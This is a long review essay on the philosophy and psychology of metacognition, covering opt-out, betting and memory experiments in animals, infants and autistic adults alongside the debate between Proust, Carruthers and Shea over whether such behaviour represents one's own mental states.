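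The rats tended to abandon uncertain trials, and their waiting differed between right and wrong choices for the same mixture. The researchers also recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, where the firing of about 20 per cent of neurons predicted the outcome of the decision. According to Proust, this firing tracked accuracy and could not readily be explained by the average reward for each stimulus or by a more complex history of rewards.

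Zakrzewski and colleagues (2014) had monkeys classify patterns of dots as sparse or dense. Correct answers earned tokens on the screen, but a single error wiped out all the tokens a monkey had gathered. After seeing a pattern, a monkey could "cash out" to secure its tokens. Cashing out led to a time-out, and the monkey still had to classify the pattern afterwards.

Suppose the monkey has n tokens, a chance p of being right, and a right answer adds one token. Answering immediately is worth p(n + 1) tokens on average. If the time-out costs as much as c tokens, cashing out first is worth n − c + p. Cashing out is therefore better when

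n(1 − p) > c.

If c is 0.5, a monkey with two tokens should answer immediately when it is 90 per cent likely to be right, but cash out first when it is only 60 per cent likely to be right. With eight tokens, it should cash out first even at 90 per cent. To do well, it has to combine the size of the stake with its chance of error.

The monkeys often cashed out when they were uncertain. Proust notes that cashing out did not remove the hard pattern and led to a time-out, which the monkeys disliked. A monkey that only wanted to escape an unpleasant stimulus would therefore have had no reason to cash out, which answers a common objection to opt-out tests. However, the rule for cashing out, like the opt-out rule, does not refer to any mental state.

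### Infants and young children

Goupil and Kouider (2016) measured persistence in infants aged 12 and 18 months. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two opaque boxes, and a curtain then covered the boxes for a variable time. When the curtain opened, the infant pointed to a box and could then search it. The toy was out of reach in a pocket inside, so search time showed how long the infant was willing to persist.

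Goupil and Kouider found that the effect of delay on how long infants searched depended on whether they had pointed correctly. Proust takes this as support for a metacognitive explanation over one in which infants search longer only because a recent event leaves a stronger memory. But memories differ in strength even after equal delays. A strong memory of a toy in the left-hand box could lead an infant both to point there and to search longer, in which case the infant would need only a memory of the toy. A related study with Romand-Monnier found that 20-month-olds, who cannot yet report their own mental states, asked adults for help when a choice was too difficult.

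Older children can answer questions about their confidence, so experimenters can compare what they do with what they say. Paulus, Proust and Sodian (2013) taught children aged about three and a half to pair animals with objects. In the test, the children chose the object that went with an animal from four options, then rated their confidence on a row of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they did not, but they looked longer at the high-confidence faces when they had answered correctly.

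This is good evidence that information about accuracy can guide where a child looks without affecting the child's explicit judgment, but it does not establish why the child looks there. A child may look at a happier face because the answer came easily, which is roughly Proust's view, or because the child expects a good outcome.

Lyons and Ghetti (2013) found a closer link between behaviour and speech in children aged three, four and five, whose choices to skip questions matched their spoken confidence. The researchers had first taught the children which words went with their feelings of uncertainty. Bernard, Proust and Clément (2014) left out this training and found that three-year-olds still skipped hard visual trials sensibly. How well they did this did not correlate with their scores on false-belief tests, which check whether a child understands that someone can believe something untrue.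 The two results are compatible, since teaching may connect a signal children already use to words they are still learning to apply.

Adults can also control their behaviour without being able to report on it. Shea and colleagues cite experiments in which people slowed down after errors they did not know they had made, and describe a neurological patient who adapted to a task's difficulty although she felt no mental effort. Nicholson and colleagues found almost no correlation between adults' performance on an animal-style opt-out task and the accuracy of their explicit confidence judgments.

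### Reward learning with a noisy signal

Some psychologists think that ordinary reward learning can produce opting out. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) proposed a simple model in which an animal perceives each stimulus imprecisely and tends to choose the response that has brought the most reward for what it perceives. Le Pelley (2012) also argued for an associative explanation. Proust acknowledges that such models have an advantage over vague appeals to insight, because they specify exactly what the animal learns and can be run on a computer.

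An invented example based on the rats' task shows how much such a model can do. Half the odour mixtures are mostly A and half are mostly B. A mostly-A mixture gives the rat a strong impression of A on a quarter of trials, a weak impression of A on half, and a weak impression of B on the other quarter. For mostly-B mixtures, A and B are swapped. Strong impressions are therefore always right, and weak ones are right two times in three. A rat that always followed its impression, and learned only how often reward came after each kind, would value a strong one at 1 and a weak one at 0.67.

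When the rat is right about mixtures that are mostly A, a third of its impressions are strong and two-thirds are weak, so their average value is 0.78. When it is wrong, all its impressions are weak and worth 0.67. It would therefore wait longer after right choices than after wrong ones, even though the odour was the same. If the rat could also decline the test for a sure reward worth 0.8, it would do so whenever its impression was weak. Its accuracy would be 75 per cent on forced tests and 100 per cent on the tests it chose to take.

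Hampton found the same pattern, and Crystal (2019) recalls that the field came to consider Hampton's approach the gold standard. The example also weakens Proust's argument that, because the same stimulus led to both right and wrong choices, reward learning cannot explain the rats' waiting. That argument holds if rewards attach to the odour itself, but not if they attach to the rat's impression of it. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, concluded from such models that low-level mechanisms could explain the data from existing methods. Smith and colleagues accept that models of this type reproduce some results, and the dolphin's behaviour is an obvious candidate for one of them.

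The objection is harder to apply to an experiment that Smith and colleagues published in 2006. Monkeys classified patterns as sparse or dense but got no feedback until the end of a block of trials. They then received all their rewards together, followed by all their penalties, so they could not tell which answer had earned which. One of the two monkeys still declined sensibly, and he kept doing so on new ranges of density, where he had never received immediate feedback on a hard trial.

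He declined equally often at two levels of density, although he was right 95 per cent of the time at one and 24 per cent at the other. If he had been guided by past rewards, he would have declined far more often at the second level. With two answers to choose from, 24 per cent is worse than guessing, so he was making a systematic mistake there and apparently did not notice. How often he declined depended on how ambiguous the patterns were to him, even where this lost him rewards.

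This evidence comes from only one monkey, and he received brief immediate feedback on the easiest patterns in each new range, which may have taught him something about the patterns in between. Transfer from perception to memory, as in the betting experiment, is a separate problem for the model, because values attached to particular visual impressions should not carry over to a memory test. The model could explain the transfer if the monkeys relied on a cue present in both tasks, such as slowness, but the monkeys in the experiment by Cai and colleagues did not normally use slowness.

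An associative theorist can reply that a weak memory is just another stimulus, inside the animal. Smith and colleagues object that calling everything a stimulus hides large psychological differences between reacting to an unpleasant tone and reacting to a faint memory. Hampton's view softens this disagreement, because he saw no reason to think that a private signal controls behaviour by different rules from a light or a sound. Reward learning could then explain how an animal learns to decline a test when the signal is weak, but would leave open what the signal is and what, if anything, it represents. Shea and colleagues also think that simple reinforcement learning could underlie the animals' use of internal cues, but they still count that use as metacognition.

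### Points of agreement

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that low-level associative learning, such as learning to avoid external stimuli that have brought little reward, cannot fully explain the behaviour of nonhuman primates, and that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. The evidence is weaker for pigeons and dogs, and results for capuchin monkeys are mixed. Carruthers and Williams deny that these animals are metacognitive, but they do not base their argument on associative learning, and they accept that the animals make flexible decisions.

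Metacognitive control also draws on general mental resources. Hampton reports that giving monkeys a second task at the same time impaired their metacognitive judgments more than the underlying judgments. Internal cues play a part too. Shea and colleagues cite recordings in which animals' choices followed neural signals more closely than they followed the external stimulus. Researchers still disagree about what this control involves.

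## First-order explanations of the same behaviour

Carruthers and Williams base their alternative to the metacognitive explanation on research into how people choose under risk. On their account, both people and monkeys think about what will happen if they act one way or another.

### Control and content

Smith and colleagues sometimes suggest that executive processes are metacognitive because they are higher than other processes in a hierarchy of control. Carruthers and Williams reply that a process can control another without representing it. A thermostat, for example, controls a boiler, but its reading represents the temperature of the room.

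Carruthers and Williams also give an example that involves both monitoring and control. The brain has a system that scans things a person is not attending to, such as background conversations and half-activated memories, and draws attention to any that seem relevant. For example, it lets a guest at a party notice her own name in a conversation across the room. This system monitors other processes and affects what they do, yet nobody calls it metacognitive. They explain that it assesses what the voices are saying and represents nothing about the guest's hearing.

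The example shows that monitoring and control are not enough for metacognition if metacognition requires one process to be about another. It is a weaker objection to Proust's account, because the cues she describes, such as the delay before a name comes to mind, are not part of what the monitored process is about. A closer comparison would be a system that responded to how long it took to understand each sentence, regardless of the sentence's content.

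### Declining because the risk looks bad

In Carruthers and Williams's account of declining, a monkey sees a pattern that might be sparse or dense. It imagines pressing "dense" and, knowing how the experiment works, foresees that this may well bring a dull time-out and no food, so the imagined action feels bad. Imagining "sparse" feels bad for the same reason. Declining leads straight to the next trial and feels neutral or mildly good. The monkey takes the option that feels best. Its uncertainty causes this choice, but it does not need to represent that uncertainty.

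People who do the same tasks say that they declined because they felt uncertain, and Smith and colleagues cite this in favour of a metacognitive reading. Carruthers and Williams think it is weak evidence. People constantly explain behaviour by mental states, so anyone who looks back on a declined trial will correctly attribute it to uncertainty. They may not have been aware of the uncertainty when they chose, and even if they were, the awareness may not have affected their choice. A 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people are poor at identifying which of their thoughts caused an action.

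The account also fits a finding that monkeys decline less well when they have a second task that demands attention. Carruthers points out that imagining an action occupies working memory, which holds information for immediate use, so a competing task should interfere with the imagining.

Great apes behave much as the account predicts when they can see the risks. In *Great Apes' Risk-Taking Strategies in a Decision Making Task*, apes could take a safe reward or look for another reward under one of several cups. They took the safe reward more often when it was larger, when there were more cups, and when they had not seen where the other reward was hidden. When they had not seen it hidden, they found it on 47, 31 and 24 per cent of trials with two, three and four cups, which is close to chance. Not knowing where the reward was affected their choices in the same way as adding cups.

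However, the monkey in the dots task cannot see its chance of success the way an ape can see the number of cups. If the pattern is new, it also cannot rely on past rewards for that pattern, so its estimate has to come partly from how the judgment is going. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), which Carruthers co-wrote, suggests a source for this estimate. Easy tasks run fluently, fluency feels pleasant, and people in a good mood take more risks. The paper also distinguishes ease of processing from awareness that processing is easy.

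Proust and Carruthers both think that fluency produces a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, which guides the choice. Proust thinks the feeling concerns how the monkey's own cognitive activity is likely to turn out, while Carruthers thinks it concerns the act of pressing the key. The monkey would decline on the same trials on either account.

### Memory and curiosity

Carruthers applies his description of the monkey's strategy in memory tests to people too. A person might say "If I could recall the picture, I took the test", but to follow the strategy she only needs to ask herself what was on the screen, which is a question about the world. Carruthers and Williams add that having a memory just means acting one way with it and another way without it.

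Faint memories are harder to explain in first-order terms. Carruthers writes that the animal should take the test if its image is "sufficiently vivid", but vividness is a property of the image, since a faint memory of a parrot doesn't represent the parrot as faint. He could reply that a faint memory just contains less. Suppose the day's four pictures include two red ones, and a monkey remembers only that it saw something red. It has a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly, and it could work this out from what it remembers about the screen, without representing the memory as faint. This reply works for memories that have lost detail, but not for a complete memory that arrives slowly, if the slowness affects the choice.

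Carruthers and Williams give a similar explanation of a 2015 experiment by Beran and colleagues. After answering a memory test correctly, chimpanzees moved to a hopper where a reward would be briefly available, but they stayed away after a wrong answer. They could have done this by judging that the picture they had touched was the one on the screen earlier. The same explanation could cover monkeys that bet more on correct answers.

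Animals also look for information they lack. If a monkey knows that food is in one of two places but has not seen which, it looks before choosing. A person who did this would say they looked because they didn't know where the food was and wanted to find out, which mentions a belief and a desire about knowledge. Carruthers and Williams think this explanation is wrong even for people. They treat curiosity as an emotion-like state whose content is a question, such as "where the food is". Failing to recall the location triggers this state without the animal representing its own ignorance, and the state drives the animal to search until it acquires a belief that answers the question.

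The evidence for these explanations comes from creatures that few researchers credit with metacognition. Pigeons give up a good part of their food to learn a few seconds early whether any is coming, although knowing does not change the outcome. Ten-month-old infants who have seen an object apparently pass through a wall bang it on a surface when they get it, while those who saw it apparently float drop it. They seem to be testing whether it is solid or whether it will fall.

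The account has more trouble explaining why capuchin monkeys and pigeons fail some information-seeking tests that macaques pass. Carruthers and Williams suggest that the species differ in cognitive style, with capuchins trying everything quickly and macaques being more cautious. They offer no independent evidence that this difference explains the failures. They also propose an experiment to test whether seeking information is metacognitive. If it is, a second task that requires people to judge their own confidence should interfere with it more than an equally hard task that does not. They predict no difference.

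### Capuchins and the cost of guessing

A study of capuchins had already provided an argument against Carruthers. In *The Psychological Organization of "Uncertainty" Responses and "Middle" Responses*, Beran, Smith and colleagues gave six capuchins two tasks with sparse and dense patterns. The monkeys could classify patterns of medium density as "middle" in one task and decline them in the other. Subias and colleagues report that the capuchins used the "middle" response well but rarely declined, even when errors brought penalties.

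Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009), in *Metacognition is prior*, took the capuchins' failure to learn to decline trials as evidence that declining is not a first-order skill. If it were, the capuchins should have learned it, since they are good at first-order tasks and had received the rewards they needed. Carruthers and Ritchie (2012) proposed instead that capuchins are less sensitive to risk than macaques.

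The opt-out rule shows why this might matter. When declining earns nothing, it is the better choice if the chance of being right is below L / (1 + L), where L is how much the monkey dislikes a time-out relative to how much it likes the food for a right answer. A guess between two answers is right half the time, so declining beats guessing only if the monkey dislikes the time-out more than it likes the food (L > 1). With six answers, a guess is right one time in six, and declining is better whenever L is greater than 0.2.

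*What are my chances?* reports an experiment in which monkeys had to find the largest of six stimuli. All the rhesus monkeys, including some that had never used the opt-out response before, avoided the hardest trials. Most of the capuchins now declined some trials, though less often than the rhesus monkeys did. Carruthers and Williams credit this finding to Beran and colleagues and say it confirms the 2012 proposal.

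The result rebuts the argument that capuchins lack a special ability needed to decline. It does not support a first-order reading over Proust's, because any theory with a threshold predicts that an animal will decline more when the expected reward for guessing is lower. On Proust's account, the capuchins may have had a usable signal of uncertainty all along, but little reason to act on it.

### Opting out and judging one's confidence

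Carruthers thinks people know their own minds with the same ability they use to work out what others think and feel, which psychologists call mindreading. He predicted that people who find mindreading difficult would still decline hard trials sensibly, but would judge their own uncertainty less accurately. He suggested testing this on autistic people, who often have such difficulties.

Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2019), again including Carruthers, tested this in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* with 21 autistic adults and 22 others of similar age and IQ. Participants had three seconds to click on the longer of two lines, or on the patch with more dots. A right answer won 10 pence, a wrong one lost 10 pence, and clicking a red arrow skipped the trial at no cost. In a separate explicit task they had no arrow, but after each answer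 they clicked "yes" or "no" to "Are you confident?" Everyone did the arrow task first, so that the confidence question could not influence how they used the arrow.

The researchers scored the explicit judgments with a statistic called gamma. Let a and b be the numbers of right and wrong answers given with confidence, and c and d the numbers of right and wrong answers given without it. Then

G = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc).

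Someone who gets 42 of 60 trials right, and is confident on 36 of those and 10 of the 18 errors, scores (36 × 8 − 10 × 6) / (36 × 8 + 10 × 6), or about 0.66. A score of 0 means confidence carries no information about accuracy.

Autistic adults and the comparison group both skipped harder trials than they answered, to a similar degree. The autistic adults had lower gamma scores, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, although they were as accurate as the comparison group at the lines and dots. Across all participants, the tendency to skip harder trials correlated with gamma at only 0.12. Scores on mindreading tests accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in gamma and less than 1 per cent of the variation in skipping. Nicholson and colleagues concluded that skipping hard trials does not require metarepresentation.

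The payoffs make this evidence weaker than it looks. A wrong answer lost as much as a right one won, and skipping earned nothing, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 0.5. With two answers to choose from, that chance is never below 0.5, so skipping could raise expected winnings only by saving someone from running out of time, which cost 30 pence. Autistic participants skipped only 6 per cent of trials and the others 13 per cent, or about four and eight trials each. Scores based on so few trials are noisy, which makes correlations harder to detect. In a sample of 43 people, a correlation of 0.12 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4.

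In 2020 the team repeated the comparison with a betting task like the one Kornell and colleagues gave monkeys. Twenty-five autistic children and adolescents and 25 others, aged about 13 on average, judged which of two patches was lighter or denser. They then clicked a triangle to win or lose 30 points, or a circle to win or lose 10. In the explicit task, "yes" and "no" to the question about confidence had the same payoffs. The correlation between the two tasks was almost zero.

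A second experiment tested 160 students without autism. Half of them did one of the two tasks while listening to short phrases and naming the speaker's feelings, which occupies their mindreading ability. In a third experiment, 62 more people did the explicit task while naming the speaker's sex.

The researchers scored each person's confidence by dividing how well it separated right answers from wrong ones by how well the person could tell the patches apart. A score of 1 means, roughly, that the person's confidence reflected all the information behind their answers.

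| Participants and condition | Betting task | "Are you confident?" |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children and adolescents | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| Other children and adolescents | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| Students, task alone | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Students, also naming the speaker's feelings | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| Adults, also naming the speaker's sex (ordinary sentences) | not tested | 1.02 |
| Adults, also naming the speaker's sex (reversed word order) | not tested | 1.73 |

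None of the differences in the betting column was statistically significant. In the last column, the autistic participants and the students who named feelings scored significantly lower than their comparison groups, while naming the speaker's sex made no significant difference. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that naming feelings may be harder than naming a person's sex, in which case it would disrupt confidence judgments by using up attention. Individual scores also varied widely. The students who named feelings averaged 0.02, with a standard deviation of 3.98.

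The betting task has the same weakness as the red arrow. The triangle's average reward is three times the circle's, so anyone who is more likely right than wrong does best by always choosing the triangle. Kornell's monkeys had a better reason to choose the low-confidence icon, because it guaranteed them a reward.

Still, the results are consistent across two samples and two kinds of task. Smith and colleagues see declining as an early form of the self-awareness that people express in words. The results are a problem for this view because an early form of an ability should share something with the later one. They are less of a problem for Proust, who treats procedural and conceptual metacognition as separate abilities, and they fit her team's results with three-year-olds. Carruthers and Williams grant that two separate abilities could explain the results, but see little reason to believe there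 is a second one.

They also argue that if monkeys had metacognition, natural selection should have sharpened it in humans, who depend so heavily on learning and negotiation. Instead, human metacognition is only weakly accurate, develops late and varies between cultures. But these findings mostly concern explicit judgments. If those judgments are unrelated to declining, as the team's own results suggest, their weakness is little evidence about whatever guides declining.

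Couchman and colleagues argue for the opposite conclusion on evolutionary grounds. They say that no known species can read minds but lacks metacognition, and ask how the first mindreading animal could have attributed wants to another animal without any grasp of its own. The claim about species assumes that declining a test is metacognitive, which Carruthers denies.

### Judging the trial instead of oneself

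The psychologist Josef Perner raised a simpler objection, which Langland-Hassan calls "Perner's Challenge". An animal that declines a trial may have judged only that the trial is difficult. Difficulty depends on the animal's abilities, but a judgment of difficulty need not be about the animal's own mind. Whether a room feels hot similarly depends on the person in it, yet we don't usually take "this room is hot" to be a judgment about one's own mind. This explanation also covers monkeys that keep declining sensibly when the stimuli change, because new trials can be difficult in the same way as old ones.

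Langland-Hassan notes that Proust relies on Hampton's rules, which exclude responses based on environmental cues, but that she does not say whether difficulty is such a cue. If it is, the existing experiments violate the rules, and if it isn't, she has to explain how it differs from a cue like the heat of a room.

Hampton's memory experiment suggests that judging a test to be difficult differs from judging a room to be hot. A thermometer could check whether the room is hot, but no measurement of the test would reveal which trials were difficult for the monkey. After a given delay, the test was the same on every trial, and only whether the monkey still remembered the picture varied. Its judgment of difficulty therefore carried information about its own memory rather than about the test. Perner could still reply that carrying information about a memory is not the same as representing it.

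Langland-Hassan accepts that the tasks need only a judgment of difficulty, but argues that they are still relevant to metacognition. He draws on the theory, which the philosophers Gareth Evans and Alex Byrne have defended, that people learn what they believe by looking outward. To find out whether you believe it is raining, you consider whether it is raining, and if you conclude that it is, you can safely infer that you believe so. The theory doesn't explain how you learn that you have no opinion about the weather, because you could not infer that from any fact about the weather. Langland-Hassan suggests that people use a further rule for this: if a question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer. A monkey can judge that a question is difficult, and a person with the concept of uncertainty can go on to infer that they do not know the answer.

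This gives animal research a clear place in the study of self-knowledge, but it conflicts with Proust's view that procedural metacognition is a separate ability that is metacognitive in its own right. She regards this way of attributing beliefs to oneself as shallow and merely verbal. The proposal also predicts that people who are good at detecting difficulty will tend to be good at judging their own confidence. Nicholson and colleagues found no sign of this, although they could have missed a modest link with their samples. The rule also does not cover every case. People asked for a stranger's telephone number know immediately that they do not have it, without finding the question difficult.

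*Submetacognition*, a 2026 conference abstract, offers a different first-order explanation: animals and people guide their actions by tracking their own behaviour and rarely, if ever, need to represent their own mental states. This extends to the self a 2014 argument by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, that an ape can mislead a higher-ranking one by tracking where the other ape looks, without representing what it thinks. The proposal works well for a monkey that declines because it notices itself hesitating, but less well for Hampton's monkeys, which chose before they saw the test, unless something like an attentive posture differed between the trials they remembered and those they had forgotten.

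### A gatekeeper between plans

Carruthers suggested in 2008 that some species have a gatekeeper for conflicting plans. When two plans are too close in strength, this mechanism stops the animal from acting on the stronger one and sets it looking for more information. Couchman and colleagues argue that this gatekeeper is already metacognitive, because it assesses whether the outputs of first-order cognition can produce a correct response and changes the animal's strategy, as a second-order process does.

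Some evidence suggests that animals have such a gatekeeping mechanism. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which Suda and Call recorded how long apes hesitated over problems of varying difficulty. The apes answered quickly when they were nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and hesitated longer on problems in between. A gatekeeper would produce this pattern if the apes were strongly drawn to a wrong answer on the hardest problems, because no competing answer would be close enough to delay their choice.

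Whether the mechanism counts as second-order depends on how it works. A pair of scales with nearly equal weights fails to tip, yet nothing in the scales represents the weights as nearly equal. If the monkey's plans simply block each other when they are close in strength, Carruthers can likewise say that nothing in the monkey represents them as close. This reply is harder to defend if the mechanism computes the difference in strength between the plans and compares it with a cutoff that changes with the stakes, as in Proust's accumulator model. The mechanism would then contain a signal whose function is to register how close the decision is, which is a fact about the decision process rather than the dots.

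### Fly-swatting

Proust (2019) objects to settling questions by definition, and she applies this objection to her own view. She says that drawing a verbal distinction between procedural and conceptual metacognition is no evidence that both exist. In a commentary on another theory, Perner and Dienes complained that it was unclear to them what exactly "metacognition" meant.

A loose definition of metacognition lets in too much. When someone swings at a fly, the brain predicts where the hand will go, compares the prediction with signals from the eyes and the arm, and corrects the swing. It also uses the errors to improve later predictions. Langland-Hassan points out that if metacognition occurs wherever one cognitive process has the function of monitoring, controlling or calibrating another, then swatting flies and jumping rope count as metacognitive events. The study of metacognition would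 then no longer serve its original goal of understanding how a creature is aware of its own mind.

Proust restricts metacognition to activities whose goal is information, which seems to exclude swinging a swatter to hit a fly. But the monkey judging dots wants food and needs information only as a means to it, just as the person with the swatter needs to see where the fly is.

Asking what the monitoring signal represents is more helpful. In the swing, the error signal represents the distance between where the hand is and where it should be, which is a fact about the body. In the dots task, the margin between the two counts indicates how reliable the judgment is. A definition that requires a signal of the second kind would exclude most of fly-swatting, along with the attention and salience systems that Carruthers and Williams describe. Some motor control would remain a borderline case, because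 the brain also weighs visual and bodily signals by their reliability when it combines them. The definition would need a theory of when an internal signal represents a cognitive process. Carruthers himself later accepted a limited "model-free" kind of metacognition that involves no concepts of mental states.

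## Representing one's own cognitive processes without concepts

Shea and colleagues decide whether an internal signal represents a cognitive process by asking what the signal correlates with and whether the system uses it for control. Neither condition requires concepts or consciousness, so an animal could represent its own cognition without ever having a thought like "I am unsure". Such a representation would fall between that kind of thought and noetic feelings as Proust describes them, which are not metarepresentations.

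### From information to representation

Shea and colleagues use "information" to mean only a correlation. A tree's rings carry information about its age whether or not anyone counts them. Metacognitive information is information about a property of a cognitive process, and a brain may contain a lot of it without ever using it. The information becomes a metacognitive representation when the brain represents it and uses it for control.

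Their main example is a group of neurons whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. Take three of these neurons, and suppose that an average of 40 spikes per second represents 10 centimetres. If they fire at 39, 40 and 41, their rates are close together. If they fire at 20, 40 and 60, the average still represents 10 centimetres, but it is more likely to be wrong because the rates are further apart. The variance of the rates, which is their average squared distance from the mean, is below 1 in the first case and about 267 in the second. It therefore carries information about how reliable the percept is.

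The variance affects behaviour only if something responds to it. Shea and colleagues cite research by Ernst and Banks on people who see and touch the same object. People combine the two senses in a statistically optimal way, giving more weight to the less variable one. If sight gives a length s with variance A, and touch gives a length t with variance B, the best estimate is

w × s + (1 − w) × t, where w = B / (A + B).

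Suppose a line's length is estimated at 10 centimetres by sight, with a variance of 1, and at 13 centimetres by touch, with a variance of 4. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives sight 80 per cent of the weight, and the combined estimate is 10.6 centimetres. If the light fades and the variance of the visual estimate rises to 16, sight gets only 20 per cent of the weight and the combined estimate becomes 12.4 centimetres, although sight still represents the line as 10 centimetres long. Shea and colleagues propose that if the brain uses information about reliability to set these weights, that information counts as a metacognitive representation and its use as metacognition.

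Nagel used almost the same case, people relying less on sight at dusk, to show that the brain can adjust to unreliable information without a separate monitor. The two verdicts differ because the brain could do the weighting in two ways. Scattered activity might have less effect on later neurons without anything estimating its reliability. Or a later process might take the variance as its input and produce an estimate of reliability, which could be wrong. For example, a process that had learned to expect little noise might treat a noisy percept as reliable. Only this second arrangement clearly contains a representation of reliability. One sign of such a representation would be that the system could use the same estimate for other purposes, such as deciding whether to look again or decline to answer.

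Even then, the estimate might be about the line. The mean and the variance together could represent that the line is probably between 8 and 12 centimetres long, a first-order content with a margin of error. Similarly, the chance that the answer "dense" is right is also the chance that the pattern is dense. Correlation cannot settle which content the signal has, because the variance goes up both in dim light and when the neurons are noisy. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, argue that recent theories that define representation purely by information cannot accommodate metarepresentations, which they consider a defect because metarepresentations help to explain many cognitive abilities. Shea's position therefore depends on how the brain uses the signal.

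The definition excludes control that relies only on representations of goals or of the value of an outcome. It includes control that represents two incompatible actions as active at once, so Carruthers's gatekeeper between plans would be metacognitive if it represented the conflict. Shea and colleagues call the simple form "system 1 metacognition" because they think it is fast and automatic, need not be conscious, and suffers little when a person is busy with something else. They distinguish it from the explicit metacognition that people report in words, which they think helps people coordinate with each other.

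Hampton reports that a second task impaired monkeys' metacognitive judgments more than the underlying judgments, which fits poorly with the claim that the simple form of metacognition is automatic. The second task may have interfered only with the monkeys' choice of how to respond to the signal, but the result still suggests that declining a test is not wholly automatic.

### Reward prediction errors

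Shea's best-known example of a simple metarepresentation comes from research on learning. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea (2014) counts a signal as a metarepresentation if its correctness condition, meaning what has to be the case for it to be accurate, concerns the content of another representation. The remark that a price tag shows too low a price meets this test, but the remark that the tag is torn does not, because it concerns the tag and not the price it shows.

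A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal received and the reward it expected. If V is the expected reward for an action, r is the reward received and α is the learning rate, then

error = r − V, and new V = V + α × error.

Suppose a monkey expects four drops of juice for pressing a lever and gets six. The error is +2, and with a learning rate of 0.25 the expectation rises to 4.5. Proust's rule for learning from confidence uses the same arithmetic.

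Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a signal like this in the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. Their monkeys had learned that a cue, such as a light or a sound, came about a second before juice. The neurons fired more when the cue appeared but did not respond to the juice that followed. They did respond to juice that came without a cue, and when the cue appeared but no juice followed, their firing fell below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. Their firing therefore tracked the difference between expected and actual reward, since neurons that tracked the reward itself would have responded to the juice every time.

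Shea argues that an error signal of +2 is correct only if the stored expectation is two drops below what the monkey received. The content of the expectation is part of what makes the signal right or wrong, so the signal is a metarepresentation. Shea thinks it also works as an instruction to raise or lower the expectation in proportion to the error. The monkey doesn't need a concept of expectation for the signal to play either role.

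Carruthers criticised Shea's proposals in 2021 and argued that appraisals of mental effort are the most plausible cases of metacognition without concepts. A principle that Carruthers and Williams applied to attention in 2019 also suggests an objection. They pointed out that the attention system checks unattended perceptions and memories for relevance by assessing what these represent, without representing the perceptions or memories themselves. The reward signal might likewise represent only that pressing the lever brought two more drops of juice than usual, and so not be about any of the animal's own representations.

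Shea can reply that the signal's effect favours the metarepresentational reading. A thermostat responds to a gap between actual and set temperature by changing the room's temperature, whereas the brain responds to a gap between actual and expected reward by changing the expectation. A description that mentions only juice leaves out the expectation, which is what the signal corrects. This reply is strongest where the expectation is a separate state that other processes can use. In a very simple learner, the expectation might be just the strength of the tendency to press the lever. The instruction would then amount to "press this lever more", which is first-order.

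If Shea is right, metarepresentation is common, since researchers have found reward prediction errors in humans, other primates and rodents, and perhaps in insects. But his argument does not show that declining a test is metacognitive, because the error arises when the outcome is known and a monkey declines before there is any outcome. Shea and colleagues suggest one way to connect prediction errors to declining. A large error can indicate that the expectation was unreliable, and it may also produce a feeling of disfluency that people can learn to use. An animal that kept track of such errors could tell in advance which of its expectations to distrust.

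It is also uncertain how far the argument extends beyond reward. Predictive processing is a theory of the whole brain, in which a hierarchy of processes constantly predicts sensory input and uses its errors to correct itself. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* points out that these error signals are still hypothetical, whereas neuroscientists have identified the reward signals in the brain. The reward system is also much simpler, because it needs only one number for the expected reward of each behaviour and doesn't have to represent what causes what.

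### Feelings about steps of reasoning

In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea applies the middle position to conscious reasoning. He starts with the philosopher Paul Boghossian's example of an anxious man who, whenever he notices that he is having fun, finds himself concluding that the world is full of suffering. The first thought causes the second because of what it means, but, unlike in most ordinary inferences, the man has no sense that the second follows from the first.

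One explanation is that the thinker also believes that the conclusion follows. This would require concepts that young children and animals lack, and threatens a regress. If a thinker must believe "this conclusion follows" before drawing the conclusion, that belief becomes another premise, and the thinker then needs a further belief that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set of premises. The opposite approach, which explains good reasoning only by how flexibly the thinker uses information, avoids the regress but does not explain the difference that the anxious man notices.

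Shea proposes that each conscious step of inference produces a feeling of reliability or unreliability. Suppose a card that is green at the top must be red at the bottom. Most people easily conclude from a green top that the bottom is red, but have to work a little harder to conclude from a bottom that is not red that the top is not green. Both inferences are valid, but Shea suggests that the first feels more reliable. The premises trigger both the step and the feeling. The feeling does not cause the step, but it affects how confidently the thinker accepts the conclusion and whether they stop to check it.

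Thinkers learn these feelings from experience. A form of inference comes to feel less reliable when it leads to contradictions, failed expectations or disagreement from other people. Many beginning logic students infer "A" from "if A then B" and "B", which is invalid but often works in daily life. Their reasoning changes as they do exercises and get feedback, and Shea thinks their feelings very likely change too. He avoids the regress by requiring only that the feeling be reasonably reliable, so no further judgment has to approve it.

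This hypothesis goes beyond the existing experiments. Psychologists have mostly studied the "feeling of rightness", which attaches to a conclusion and depends partly on how plausible or familiar that conclusion is. They have found that people feel more confident in conclusions that follow validly, and seem to register a conflict between an intuitive answer and a logical one. A feeling about the inferential step itself could explain these results, but so could noticing that two candidate answers compete. To isolate the feeling that Shea describes, an experiment would have to vary the form of the inference while holding constant the plausibility of the conclusion and the number of competing answers.

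On Shea's account, the feeling is correct roughly when the step is reliable, meaning that its conclusion is likely to be right if its premises are. The feeling is a single graded signal, with no separate parts for "this step" and "is reliable". It can therefore be wrong, as it is for the logic students, without the thinker having a concept of reliability. Shea keeps Proust's view that feelings guide thinking without concepts, but drops her claim that misrepresentation requires concepts.

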